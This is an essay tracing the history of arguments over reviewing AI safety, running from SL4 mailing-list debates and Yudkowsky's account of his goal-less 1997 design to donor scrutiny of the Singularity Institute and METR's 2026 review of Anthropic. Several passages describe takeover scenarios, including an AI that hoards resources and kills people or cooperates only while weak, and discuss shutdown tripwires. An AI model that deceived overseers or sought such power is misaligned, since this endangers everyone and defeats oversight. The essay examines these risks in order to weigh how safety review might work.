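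In October he went further, writing "Proofs are for mathematicians" in a passage that Wilson quoted on the 24th. He compared a proof about the behaviour of a general AI with a proof that no tree could evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf. Wilson answered that an AI suited to verification would be more like ordinary software than an organism. Its designer would choose a structure that made a proof possible, whereas nobody chose the structure of trees.

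A member called Mikko had made a related objection to Goertzel in September, arguing that no automatic method can verify every possible program, because none can tell in general whether two programs do the same thing. But Mikko added that existing tools could still verify many useful properties, for example that programs would never get stuck waiting for one another.

Conway's Life shows how both sides could be partly right. Nobody can list everything that will appear on the grid, but anyone can prove that no pattern spreads by more than one cell per step, because each cell responds only to its immediate neighbours. A system can be unpredictable in most respects and still obey a limit that follows from its rules. Wilson needed a limit like that for an AI's goals. However, the limit in Life is easy to prove because it concerns single cells, while an AI's goals may depend on the entire system,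 as Goertzel had said of Novamente's node for Friendliness. Loosemore showed that a proof might be very hard to find, but not that none could exist. He almost conceded this in a postscript to *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006), which reprinted his essays. He wrote that he did not mean such an AI *must* be complex in his sense, only that there were overwhelming indications that it would be.

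### A hundred designs a week

Loosemore proposed replacing proof with experiment. He wanted software that would let someone who was not an expert programmer build 100 designs for a mind, give them the same data, compare their behavior, and try another 100 the next week. He also wanted to give small artificial minds different systems of motivation and emotion and let them interact in simple virtual worlds. Researchers could see which stayed stable, cooperated, or broke down under threat, and might even follow their thoughts.

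Wilson replied that people cannot invent designs that fast, so the 100 would have to be very simple or very similar. At that rate, researchers would test 5,200 designs a year. If a design involved just 20 yes-or-no choices, there would be about a million versions, and trying them all would take 200 years. Loosemore could have answered that he was looking for patterns and did not need to try them all. He did insist that nobody had ever systematically varied the parts of complete minds to look for stability. Wilson pointed to Eurisko, for which Lenat had tested hundreds of rules of thumb by trial and error.

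Wilson thought the experiments on motivation were broadly reasonable, and compared them with what Goertzel had long favoured. But he called the plan "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic", because researchers might learn little about a powerful mind from small ones in a toy world, and trial and error with a powerful one would "probably get everyone killed".

Loosemore was less worried because he expected an intelligent machine to choose well. In *On the dangers of AI (Phase 2)* (Loosemore, 2005), he imagined an AI whose makers had given it only curiosity. It studies its own blueprint and realises it could rebuild itself to enjoy anything, even making paperclips. Some choices might lead it to wipe out all sentient life, but compassion would prevent this. He thought it would be "slightly inclined" to choose compassion if it had no other criterion.

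Brian Atkins, one of the Institute's founders, objected that an AI that wanted only paperclips would have no reason to override that goal. Loosemore replied that he sometimes lost patience with his son and shouted, and that he would have switched off his anger for good if he could. He thought this wish came purely from self-knowledge. But presumably he regretted shouting because he loved his son, and the curious AI has no such feeling to start from. A slight inclination is also not much to rely on, and the public would again have only the designer's word for it.

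By 2011, in *Safety of human-like motivation systems*, Loosemore was proposing a motivation system as stable as a human's but without the parts that produce selfishness and aggression. He thought accidental damage was about as likely to make the AI violent as a cosmic ray was to give someone a working third arm. Wilson had already objected in 2005 that a human-like AI would lose any safety advantage unless the likeness was perfect.

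Loosemore's plan would have let outside reviewers rerun his experiments and see whether they got the same results, while the Institute had no finished proof for anyone to check in 2005. But the experiments would not have caught an AI like the one in Yudkowsky's story, which cooperated for as long as it was weak. Wilson conceded that somebody could probably build an AI without verification, given enough "brute force, neuroscience and/or luck". Today's AI companies have done roughly that, training enormous neural networks and testing them without a proof of what the networks' goals are.

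### Who would see the design

Loosemore told Wilson that he had no workable theory of Friendly AI, "just some armchair speculation". Wilson agreed that he had no such theory and said he was not working on one. But he wrote that such theories come out of years of preliminary work, and that he could see the Institute "steadily making progress" on that work. Loosemore could not see unpublished work, so he had to take Wilson's word for the progress.

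Wilson came closest to asking for outside scrutiny in his September message. He wished Yudkowsky would "publish more", and said the same criticism applied to most people working on general AI, including himself. He did not say who should examine the work, or what should happen if they found a fault. In January, Yudkowsky had given much of that job to the AI itself.

In February 2002, after Yudkowsky said that the Institute would concentrate on internal design documents instead of publications, an outsider named Harvey Newstrom asked whether any of them were ready. He wrote that he would probably pay to review them and would gladly sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement would have kept the design away from careless builders, but it would also have prevented Newstrom from warning anyone else about a fault if the Institute ignored him.

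In *Open Source AI*, Hibbard later argued for the opposite policy, that AI designers should publish their designs to prevent corruption and let many people search for errors. He wrote that designers represent all of humanity "whether they like it or not". A few experts sworn to secrecy could check a proof, but more people should read the specification, because someone no project would have thought to ask may notice what it leaves out.

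## Yudkowsky's account of his own error, and whether reviewers would have caught it

In the autumn of 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog posts about his own past, in which he concluded that the AI he had proposed in 1997 would have killed everyone. The debates over review had mostly concerned hypothetical mistakes by a designer, but this one had actually been made, and the archive shows what his critics told him about it at the time.

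### An AI that looks for its own purpose

Yudkowsky's early design gave the AI no purpose because he expected it to discover the right one. In February 1999, he told the Extropians that he could write an AI with no initial goals, and that leaving them out was simplest. A few months earlier, he had told Bostrom that it would be immoral to make sure that superintelligent machines were kind to people. He wrote that there would be a real problem if morality turned out not to bind such machines, but that he saw no way of finding out "short of trying it".

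He argued for trying it on the grounds that if life has a meaning, a superintelligence will discover that meaning and act on it, and if life has none, nothing matters, including what the superintelligence does. Either way, the builder can't go wrong. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a September 1998 message that is apparently his, concludes that the relative probabilities of the two cases don't matter.

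In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky later wrote that he had mistakenly assumed that if something is right, some argument for it must compel any mind. But a person has good reason to save a drowning child, even if no argument could persuade a chess program to do so.

Yudkowsky wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that his old design would "pointlessly wipe out the human species" and turn everything it could reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He did not set out the steps, but they are probably something like this. While the AI looks for the right goal, it gathers computers and energy because they help with almost any goal. No argument ever compels it to want anything in particular, so it keeps gathering them and kills people because they are in the way.

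### What changed his mind

Yudkowsky dated his first doubt to 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. His own premises allowed him to dismiss this, because in a meaningless world it would not be right to respect anyone's preferences. But he thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute and would presumably rather not die. He felt that someone who helps you out of altruism should not have reason to regret it, so he began to work out what morality to give an AI if it could not find one for itself.

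Atkins was one of the few people with any power over the project, because he could have withdrawn his money. Yudkowsky had imagined him objecting, but Atkins had not objected to anything.

The second push came in 2002, after Yudkowsky posted a draft paper on general intelligence online. Emil Gilliam, a reader, asked whether Yudkowsky's picture of AI was too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that people probably could not build a completely alien mind, because they would not understand it while building it. He later considered this reply an excuse.

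Yudkowsky says he gave up his attachment to humanlike designs because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write. In the plot, a mindless physical effect forced a particular outcome, and so also forced the events leading up to it. He already knew of two things that produce unlikely results, human intelligence and natural selection. This fictional third example led him to the general idea of an "optimization process", which steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Someone who thinks of an AI in these terms asks which outcomes its workings favour. If nothing in the AI favours keeping people alive, making it more intelligent will not change that.

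In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he fully realised his error in late 2002. He had built careful arguments for accepting the risk of a fundamental mistake, but such a mistake would have killed him however good the arguments were, even if his project was the best available. He concluded that he should have told himself, "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

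This was a much stricter standard than his old one, and it seems to have affected what he did. He told a commenter that because of his past failures, he had not yet written any code and had instead spent his time on theory and on preparing for someone else to take over. He also thought that admitting "I'm not ready" hurt a researcher's standing in his field, because the public and other researchers gave credit for code, or at least for being ready to write some.

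But he did not say who would decide that the ground was safe. Lara Foster, another commenter, asked him whether he would have many experts check his work before he trusted it. She wondered who they could be if he considered himself more intelligent than everyone else, and how he would know they were not yes-men. His next comment answered several other people but not her. She came closer than anyone else in the exchange to asking for independent review. Her question was a good one, since he had just described missing for six years something he now thought obvious.

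### The memoir and the messages

Yudkowsky wrote these posts about six years after the events, partly to teach readers how to admit a mistake. He warned them that he was not sure what order things had happened in, "let alone what year", and that people who were there had already corrected him once. One commenter thought the change had mostly come about a year earlier. *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index to the series by Yudkowsky and Ruby, puts the final realisation in 2003.

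The story about Atkins is also hard to date. Yudkowsky described him as funding the Institute at the time, but the Institute opened in July 2000, and in March Yudkowsky was already telling den Otter what instructions he would give an AI if there were no moral truth. Either Atkins was involved before the founding, or Yudkowsky misremembered two separate episodes as one.

The messages confirm that he changed his mind. *Re: FAI and SSSM*, a message to SL4 from December 2002, repeats the treatise's point that an AI with fixed goals will protect them from change. Such an AI is very different from one that discovers its goals by thinking. Two years later, Yudkowsky scolded Justin Corwin for an essay on the economics of AI that left out safety. He wrote that he had learned the hard way that "being the best counts for absolutely nothing", and that a project had to be adequate. By then he also believed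 that a Friendly AI must use only algorithms whose workings its designer understands. So he held the new standard by the end of 2004, whether or not it came to him in a single moment.

The messages also complicate his 2008 statement that he had never really believed in the possibility of failure. In the message of September 1998, he accepts that the reward for all his work may be a painful death for himself and the whole human race. Both statements can be true, because he had accepted that a superintelligence might kill everyone for a good reason, or in a world where nothing mattered, but not that it might do so because he had made a mistake.

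### Shane Legg and the race

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments to the new standard. As he understood it, Yudkowsky meant to find an extremely robust solution to Friendliness and only then build a powerful AI. Legg thought this was risky because someone working without a concrete design would probably miss important problems, and because solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so Yudkowsky was unlikely to be first.

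Yudkowsky answered that the two problems were not separate. Research on Friendly AI was AI research that ruled out large parts of the range of possible designs as unstable, and nobody could add "do the right thing" later as a module. He said he had already found several basic problems that looked certain to be fatal, and that other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He thought people could not see how hard the problem was until they stopped thinking about their rivals and how much time they had.

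Legg replied that this didn't change his point. He thought a small group working on a harder version of the problem with fewer methods would probably not be the first to build a powerful AI, in which case its work would not affect the future. Most researchers he talked to thought worrying about safety was nuts. He would rather have a machine that would "only probably" kill everyone than one that almost certainly would, so he wanted to maximise the safety of whichever powerful AI came first.

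Invented numbers can illustrate their disagreement. Suppose a very careful project has a 5% chance of being first, and its AI has a 90% chance of being safe. If any other winner would be fatal, the chance of a good result is 4.5%. A hastier project with a 40% chance of being first and a 20% chance of being safe would give 8%, so with these numbers Legg is right. But if the hastier project's AI has only a 2% chance of being safe, the chance of a good result falls to 0.8%, and the careful project is the better choice even though it will probably lose.

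Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, argued that incomplete safety work was worth almost nothing. He compared it to guessing a key 150 bits long. Someone who knows 100 of the bits gains little by finding ten more at the last minute, because the missing 40 still leave about a trillion possible keys. Yudkowsky liked the comparison and asked who was channelling him. Tim Tyler disagreed that the result had to be pass or fail, and expected a range of better and worse outcomes. Nesov's comparison did assume what he needed to show, that a nearly safe AI is as bad as an unsafe one. But Legg did not explain how he would know that his machine was only probably fatal. A hopeful designer could easily mistake a 2% chance that the machine is safe for a 20% chance, so an outside examiner would be useful to both men.

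A commenter called Yvain asked when it would make sense to stop researching and race. Yudkowsky replied that he had been clever enough to be dangerous for only a short time before he saw the danger and stopped, and he hoped the same would happen to anyone else who got that far. He admitted that he was "generalizing from one data point". His answer resembled his 2001 claim that the brightest researchers would handle Friendliness best, which Hibbard had attacked. William Quixote objected that intelligent people can have different values, and may work for institutions that press them to take risks. Events have favoured Quixote's view, since in 2008 Legg understood the argument for stopping, but the company he helped to found became one of the leading builders of AI.

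A commenter, Dynamically_Linked, asked whether the realisation had made Yudkowsky reconsider AI itself as a route to the Singularity. The commenter quoted a message of 9 December 2002, in which Yudkowsky had offered to share his ideas for enhancing human intelligence with anyone who would provide at least $100 million a year. He had written that humanity was not paying enough attention for that and that "Moore's Law goes on ticking", so the Institute worked on AI. The commenter could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after his change of mind. If he wrote it after, time pressure was still determining his strategy when, as he remembered it, he had stopped considering how much time was left. Yudkowsky did not address the question in his next two long comments.

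### Who had named the flaw

Several people objected to Yudkowsky's plans before he gave up the old design, though not all of their objections were about what was wrong with it.

| Critic | Main objection | Did it name the flaw? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson, 1998 | Self-improvement would run into harder and harder problems. | No |
| Bostrom, 1998 | A mind can know what is good and not want to do it. | Yes |
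| Brown, 1998 | No single being should have unlimited power. | No |
| Bostrom, 1999 | Nothing can act intelligently without goals. | In part |
| Den Otter, 1999–2000 | Goals depend on who has them. | Yes |
| Leitl, 2002 | Nobody should start an irreversible takeoff. | No |

Bostrom came closest, and very early, when he wrote on 7 December 1998 that a premium on human survival was justified "simply because we want to survive", even if it was slightly immoral (Bostrom 1998). He said that Yudkowsky was asking people to engineer their own martyrdom, and that he himself would not vote for it. Yudkowsky remembered having this thought about Atkins in 2000, although Bostrom does not appear in that story. Bostrom added that sparing humanity was sensible insurance even by Yudkowsky's standards, in case human life turned out to have great moral value.

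In February 1999 Bostrom also answered the claim that an AI needs no initial goals, using the example of a military commander who feels nothing but still has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy. If Bostrom is right, an AI whose programmer leaves out the goals will still have some, but they will be set by accident.

So at least two people on the list had seen the flaw, and neither changed Yudkowsky's mind. In his message to Corwin, he suspected that criticism had made things worse. His parents and "a number of annoying other people" had kept telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality. He thought this was false of humans, and he suspected that arguing against it had made him more likely to be wrong about machines. He did not blame the Extropians, since he believed he would have been wrong without them. This is only his guess about his own psychology, but it fits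 a familiar weakness of open criticism, which is that a designer who has to answer the same objection many times gets better at answering it, whether or not the objection is correct.

A reviewer with a veto could have stopped Yudkowsky's design without persuading him. If Bostrom had had a veto in December 1998, he would presumably have refused the design, and for the right reason. Leitl would have refused it too, but he would have refused every seed AI, so Yudkowsky would not have learned from the refusal what to fix.

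Bostrom's remedy was weaker than his criticism. He wanted to define a moral system that placed great value on human survival and give the AI a strong desire to live by it. When Yudkowsky warned that a bad definition of "human" could trap people in endless misery, Bostrom thought the risk "pretty slim". He suggested a clause that would let people overrule the AI's other laws by democratic decision. Yudkowsky was right to worry about the definition, and eight years later he raised much the same objection to Hibbard's proposal involving smiling faces. A review panel that rejected the 1997 design but then approved one like Bostrom's might have replaced one fatal flaw with another.

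### Reviewers who share a belief

A panel helps less if its members would all miss the same things. The following calculation uses invented figures and does not come from any of the participants.

Suppose a design has a fatal flaw with probability 0.2, and three independent reviewers each catch half of such flaws. Any of them can stop the launch until the designer has repaired what they found. A flaw gets past all three with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 0.125, so the risk of launching with a fatal flaw falls to 0.2 × 0.125 = 0.025.

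Now suppose that half of all fatal flaws rest on beliefs that every reviewer shares, and that no reviewer can see those flaws. Review leaves that half of the risk at 0.1 and cuts the other half to 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.0125. The total is 0.1125, more than four times the 0.025 that would remain if the reviewers shared no such beliefs.

| Who examines the design | Risk that remains |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 0.2 |
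| Three independent reviewers | 0.025 |
| Three reviewers who share the beliefs behind half the flaws | 0.1125 |
| Ten reviewers who share those beliefs | 0.1001 |
| Two who share them and one outsider who does not | 0.0625 |
| Three independent critics whom the designer heeds one time in five | 0.146 |

Adding seven more people with the same beliefs barely reduces the risk, while replacing one of the original three with an outsider nearly halves it. The outsider does not have to be as good as the others. One who caught only a fifth of the flaws would reduce the risk to 0.1, slightly lower than with a third reviewer from the same circle. This is a reply to Yudkowsky's complaint that outsiders would understand the problem less well than the people working on it.

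Most of the people who understood seed AI in 1998 were on one mailing list, which made them the obvious reviewers but also a risky choice, because they might share the designer's errors. In Yudkowsky's case, the Extropians did not share his belief that intelligence leads to morality, and Bostrom and den Otter attacked it. His case looks more like the last row of the table, in which critics see the flaw and the designer carries on, than a simple case of shared error.

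The beliefs Yudkowsky and Bostrom shared were about speed. Yudkowsky compared the Singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop. Bostrom wanted more precautions, but he answered that people should climb aboard and take the wheel, "the earlier the better". He also allowed that sooner might be better as a rule of thumb. Neither suggested not building the AI. A panel of Extropians might well have corrected the AI's morality and then approved a hurried launch. Yudkowsky's own Singularitarian list would have supplied a worse panel, because he chose its members and its rules barred discussion of whether a given future was desirable.

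### A ban that includes his own project

Yudkowsky now thinks nobody should build such a machine. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth, whoever made it and whatever they intended. They want governments to stop the work everywhere by treaty, and to uphold the treaty by force if necessary.

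In *The Plan to Singularity* he had urged his supporters to evade any regulation of AI. The book suggests that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight such chips perform very roughly 10^16 operations a second, within a factor of ten or so of the limit Hibbard proposed in 2003. Yudkowsky objected at the time that Congress could not understand the designs it would be regulating, but an inspector can count chips without understanding the designs.

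## Outside scrutiny of the Singularity Institute from 2010, and review of AI developers now

By 2010 the Singularity Institute was warning that other people's AIs would probably kill everyone, and it was asking for donations to work on the problem. It was not building an AI itself. AI developers and potential donors began to ask how outsiders could check the warning.

### A warning without a written argument

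Goertzel, until recently the Institute's nominal director of research, had a personal reason to ask. When he described his latest AI project on his blog in October 2010, readers influenced by the Institute told him they hoped the project would fail. One wrote that going ahead without being 100% sure it was safe amounted to "committing the Holocaust".

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel replied that he had never seen a clear argument for the claim behind these comments, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on related topics. He offered to revise the essay if anyone sent him a link to one. He then reconstructed the argument from what he had heard and read, and answered each premise.

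| Premise, as Goertzel reconstructed it | His answer |
| --- | --- |
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans. | Reasonably plausible, though great intelligence may tend to bring empathy with it. |
| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose its respect for them. | Human values have changed throughout history and seem fairly robust. |
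| Once an AI is intelligent enough, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it. | Possible, but very unlikely before an AI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and the path to that point will be gradual. |
| A hard takeoff will very probably end badly unless the AI's design was provably Friendly. | Nobody knows the odds. Experiments with early AIs will show what they depend on. |

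His complaint was fair, because Yudkowsky had spread his reasoning over hundreds of messages and blog posts, and a critic needs to see the premises together to find the weak one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hard takeoff has a 50% chance of happening and a 90% chance of killing everyone if it does. The risk is then 45%, which is less than "highly likely" but far too high to ignore. Goertzel rightly objected that showing something scary to be possible is very different from showing that it is likely. But review can be justified before anyone has shown that a disaster is likely, as it is when people inspect bridges.

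Goertzel also asked who would decide whether the assumptions behind a proof of safety were reasonable, "the overwhelming majority of scientists" or the Institute itself. Most scientists had never studied the question, and if the Institute were the judge, its rivals would need its permission to proceed.

He preferred to build simple AIs first, such as video game characters and robot maids, and study how they behaved. Humanity would then decide collectively whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He did not explain how humanity would reach a decision or make a builder obey it. In the same essay he wrote that humanity would not voluntarily halt technological progress, so it is hard to see how he expected a pause to happen.

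### Is it bizarre to ask for peer review?

The same year, a LessWrong reader deciding whether to donate asked what informed people outside the Institute thought of its claims. The reader had failed secondary school and estimated that learning the basics and then reading the Institute's work would take five years. Summaries of climate change were available for non-experts, and the reader wanted one for superhuman AI.

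Another member said this was getting "bizarre" and compared it to recruiting a Legion of Doom against the Institute. The reader answered that it was only a search for some form of peer review, and that Yudkowsky had recently behaved more strangely when he called someone an idiot in capital letters and removed that person's post from the site.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders replied that Yudkowsky was among the most intelligent people on the planet, had worked on the problem for years, and had reached conclusions many steps away from what most people believe. The defender said the reader lacked the education to evaluate those conclusions, so some of what Yudkowsky said was bound to look odd. The defender added that involving more people does not always improve a decision, and that nobody hands out instructions for making nuclear weapons.

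The reader asked how the defender could judge Yudkowsky's intelligence without being equally intelligent. The reader argued that the theory of evolution also requires a long chain of reasoning, but that evidence is readily available for each step, whereas the Institute seemed to be basing hypotheses on other, untested hypotheses.

The reader had the stronger argument. Physicists who design nuclear weapons check one another's calculations, even though some knowledge is dangerous. Secrecy limits who can review the work, but the work still needs review. The reader only wanted to know whether other specialists accepted the argument, and a person can ask that without being able to follow the argument.

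There were very few other specialists to ask. Members passed on the opinions of Robin Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky in 1998 about how fast an AI could improve itself. By their account, he put the chance of the Institute's main scenario, in which a small group's AI suddenly takes over the world, at about 1%, and the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI at between 1% and 50%. He thought even a 1% chance justified precautions.

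### Open code and careless builders

Goertzel wanted outsiders to see the code as well as the argument. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* that private software rarely gets as much criticism as public software. They cited a programmers' saying, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." They argued that outside theorists could look for faults in a particular design, which is more useful than debating Friendliness in general. They were also sceptical of self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They argued that secrecy would not keep such a group safe for long, because its leaders might be corrupted, somebody might seize its work by force, or a member might defect.

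They took seriously the risk that terrorists would copy an open project. They answered that much knowledge about dangerous technologies is already public and terrorists make little use of it, apparently because people with the necessary engineering skills seldom join them. They acknowledged that nobody could measure how much protection this gives.

This offers no protection against careless builders. A company in a hurry has the engineers that a terrorist group lacks, and would welcome free code. Goertzel and Pitt recognized this kind of builder when they advised developing AI and its ethics together as soon as possible, before "parties relatively unconcerned with ethics" could rush ahead by brute force. But an open project that moves quickly also shares its progress with those parties.

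Making a program public also makes it harder to act on a reviewer's warning. If the reviewer finds a fatal flaw, everyone who has a copy has to agree not to run the program, instead of a single private owner. Many of the bugs in public software are also found only when users run it and it fails, and in a hard takeoff the first failure might leave no chance to fix the program.

Goertzel and Pitt did not expect governments to solve this. They thought that nations would compete for the benefits of AI, that a ban might shift the work to "rogue nations", and that AI development would be nearly impossible to monitor. On that view, the inspectors Hibbard wanted could have done little.

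### What a prospective donor wanted to see

A donor can withhold money from a project, which gives him some power over it that a critic on a mailing list lacks. Holden Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities for donors. On a call in May 2011, he questioned Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Institute and one of the engineers who built Skype. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited the transcript together and continued the argument by email.

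Karnofsky first asked whether the Institute had produced specific papers or tools likely to make AI friendly. Tallinn said he knew little of its research, and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem. He wanted it to build tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly.

Karnofsky suggested that people with unique insights into AI ought to be able to sell something harmless along the way, such as translation or speech recognition software. This would bring in money and prestige, and give the Institute a hard test to hold itself to. Tallinn compared this to demanding that a cure for a fatal disease also have some other use.

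Finally, Karnofsky said he saw few of the technical credentials or accomplishments he would expect from people with such aims. Tallinn replied that he had been programming for most of his life and could vouch that they were very intelligent and immersed in the problem.

The commercial test has some merit, because a product's sales don't depend on how clever the programmer's friends think he is. But it measures the wrong skill, since a team could write excellent translation software and still misunderstand what a superhuman AI would do with its goals. The work might also teach the team to build powerful AI sooner. Tallinn's assurance had some value too, since he could recognise a good programmer, but he was a supporter and had just said that he knew little about the research.

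Tallinn argued that intelligence is so obviously explosive that the burden of proof falls on anyone who says the Institute's work cannot be useful. Nine years earlier, Leitl had wanted the builder of an AI to prove it safe. Tallinn's demand is much harder to defend than Leitl's, because almost any charity could ask its critics to prove its work useless.

Tallinn thought of the work as defusing a bomb. Amodei doubted that anyone understood the situation well enough for that comparison, and said the actions people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky thought people might know too little about bombs for their ideas to help the bomb squad when it came.

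Karnofsky also proposed a safer design, in which an AI would predict the results of different actions and leave people to act, much as Google Maps displays a route but does not drive the car. Tallinn replied that somebody could easily connect such a program to another one that carried out its answers. His example was a program that repeatedly queried the AI for messages to send over the internet that would remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that the machine would be enormously dangerous, but he was more worried that a person would use it to gain control of the world, which he thought research on Friendliness would do little to prevent.

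In May 2012, Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong, explaining why he did not recommend donating to the Institute. He had developed the Google Maps example into a distinction between "tool" AI and "agent" AI, which he thought the Institute had neglected. He also argued that an AI built to pursue a supposedly Friendly goal would be extremely dangerous if the theory behind it contained a mistake. He criticised the Institute for lacking impressive endorsements and for avoiding situations that would test its ideas. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, accepted much of the criticism of the organisation and described what it was doing to improve. Yudkowsky responded to the point about tools, arguing that a person can see whether a route is short but cannot foresee everything that a superhuman plan would do, so the tool would need information about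 which consequences people care about.

Karnofsky's refusal did not stop the Institute's work. Tallinn had told him the year before that the Institute seemed to have enough money for what it was doing.

### From vouching to theorems

By the autumn of 2013 the Institute had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky that autumn to ask what they were working on and why, and Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, came to argue with them. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of the meeting.

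Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should mainly plan to build its own Friendly AI or publish research that anyone could use, whether its technical problems were worth solving in either case, and whether it was attracting the right people. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of making somebody else's AI safe by handing over results when the project was about to destroy the world. He said the builders would need to have worked with that level of concern from the start. He wanted to gather people who could do the research, and his next task was to write up the open problems for them, perhaps on Facebook at first.

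Muehlhauser explained that for most of its history the organisation had worked on strategy, building a community and teaching rationality. Other groups had taken over this work, and at the beginning of 2013 he had shifted the focus to technical research, much of it in workshops. He expected this to attract more able people and make more progress with academics. How much Karnofsky's criticism contributed is unclear, but the change produced some of what he had asked for. For example, Paul Christiano had developed a result in mathematical logic from a workshop in November 2012, presented it at Harvard, and was writing it up for a journal.

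A mathematician with no stake in MIRI can check a theorem like that, which is much better than relying on Tallinn to vouch for the team. But someone else has to judge whether the theorem will help make an AI safe. Steinhardt doubted that the problem behind much of this work, how a system should reason about itself, was widely recognised as important in AI.

Steinhardt also expected more from statistical testing than MIRI did. Yudkowsky said he trusted statistics about repeated draws from the same barrel. For example, a thousand draws without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. But a superintelligence would act in circumstances its testers had never been able to create, so its next action would not be a draw from the barrel they had tested.

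Amodei suggested that badly built AIs would mostly have false beliefs about the world as well as wrong goals, and would break down before they could do much harm. Yudkowsky answered that an AI can detect its false beliefs more easily than a change in its goals. If it believes things fall upwards, it will soon make bad predictions, and the parts of it that still work can notice. If a tenth of its goals change, nothing in the world contradicts the new ones. He said that an AI had to work to be safe, but that working did not make it safe. If he was right, outside testers will find incompetence much more easily than a wrong goal, even though they most need to catch competent machines with wrong goals.

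### Geniuses and large organisations

Also in 2013, a LessWrong contributor asked why anyone expected a group as small as MIRI to compete with Google or the US Defense Department, and suspected a "lone genius bias". People like stories about solitary inventors, so they may underestimate what many ordinary researchers can do together. Corwin had said much the same to Wilson in 2005. Someone with this bias is likely to underrate reviewers too, because a reviewer's job is usually to find a mistake that someone more brilliant missed.

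One critic in the discussion called MIRI's repeated warnings about its competitors baseless and quoted Yudkowsky's remark that everyone would die if Novamente ever crossed the finish line. A defender answered that MIRI had written hundreds of pages on the argument, that Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence* would summarise it better, and that the warnings were like those of Leo Szilard, the physicist who saw that a nuclear chain reaction could make a bomb. The critic replied that software companies had also spread fear about their rivals to gain power.

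Szilard is a better model than the defender may have intended. In 1939 he and other physicists measured the neutrons that uranium gives off when it splits, and separate laboratories got similar results. MIRI could not offer such a measurement. But the forthcoming book did at least put the argument in one place, as Goertzel had requested in 2010, and Muehlhauser was already going through a draft with people from the workshops.

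### Reviewers inside the companies in 2026

Large companies now build the most powerful AIs, and one of them, Anthropic, has let outside reviewers into its offices. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined data on how much AI was speeding up AI research there. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about this feedback loop in 1998.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's reviewers were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, working the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time jobs between them. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal figures on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.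 They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

The public has to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could say when a conclusion depended on redacted evidence, but readers cannot check that evidence.

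Even so, the reviewers found information that was missing from Anthropic's own publications. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company told the public in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of 2. The private version of the report put the central estimate just under 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

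Anthropic chose METR as an evaluator, whereas a government would not normally let a bank pick its own examiner. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, and has disclosed that some of them have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. Gyges also points out that Karnofsky, who once asked the Singularity Institute for its credentials, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that the foundation he used to run had funded the organisation from which METR grew. None of this shows that METR's findings are wrong, and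 it did publish some that were awkward for Anthropic.

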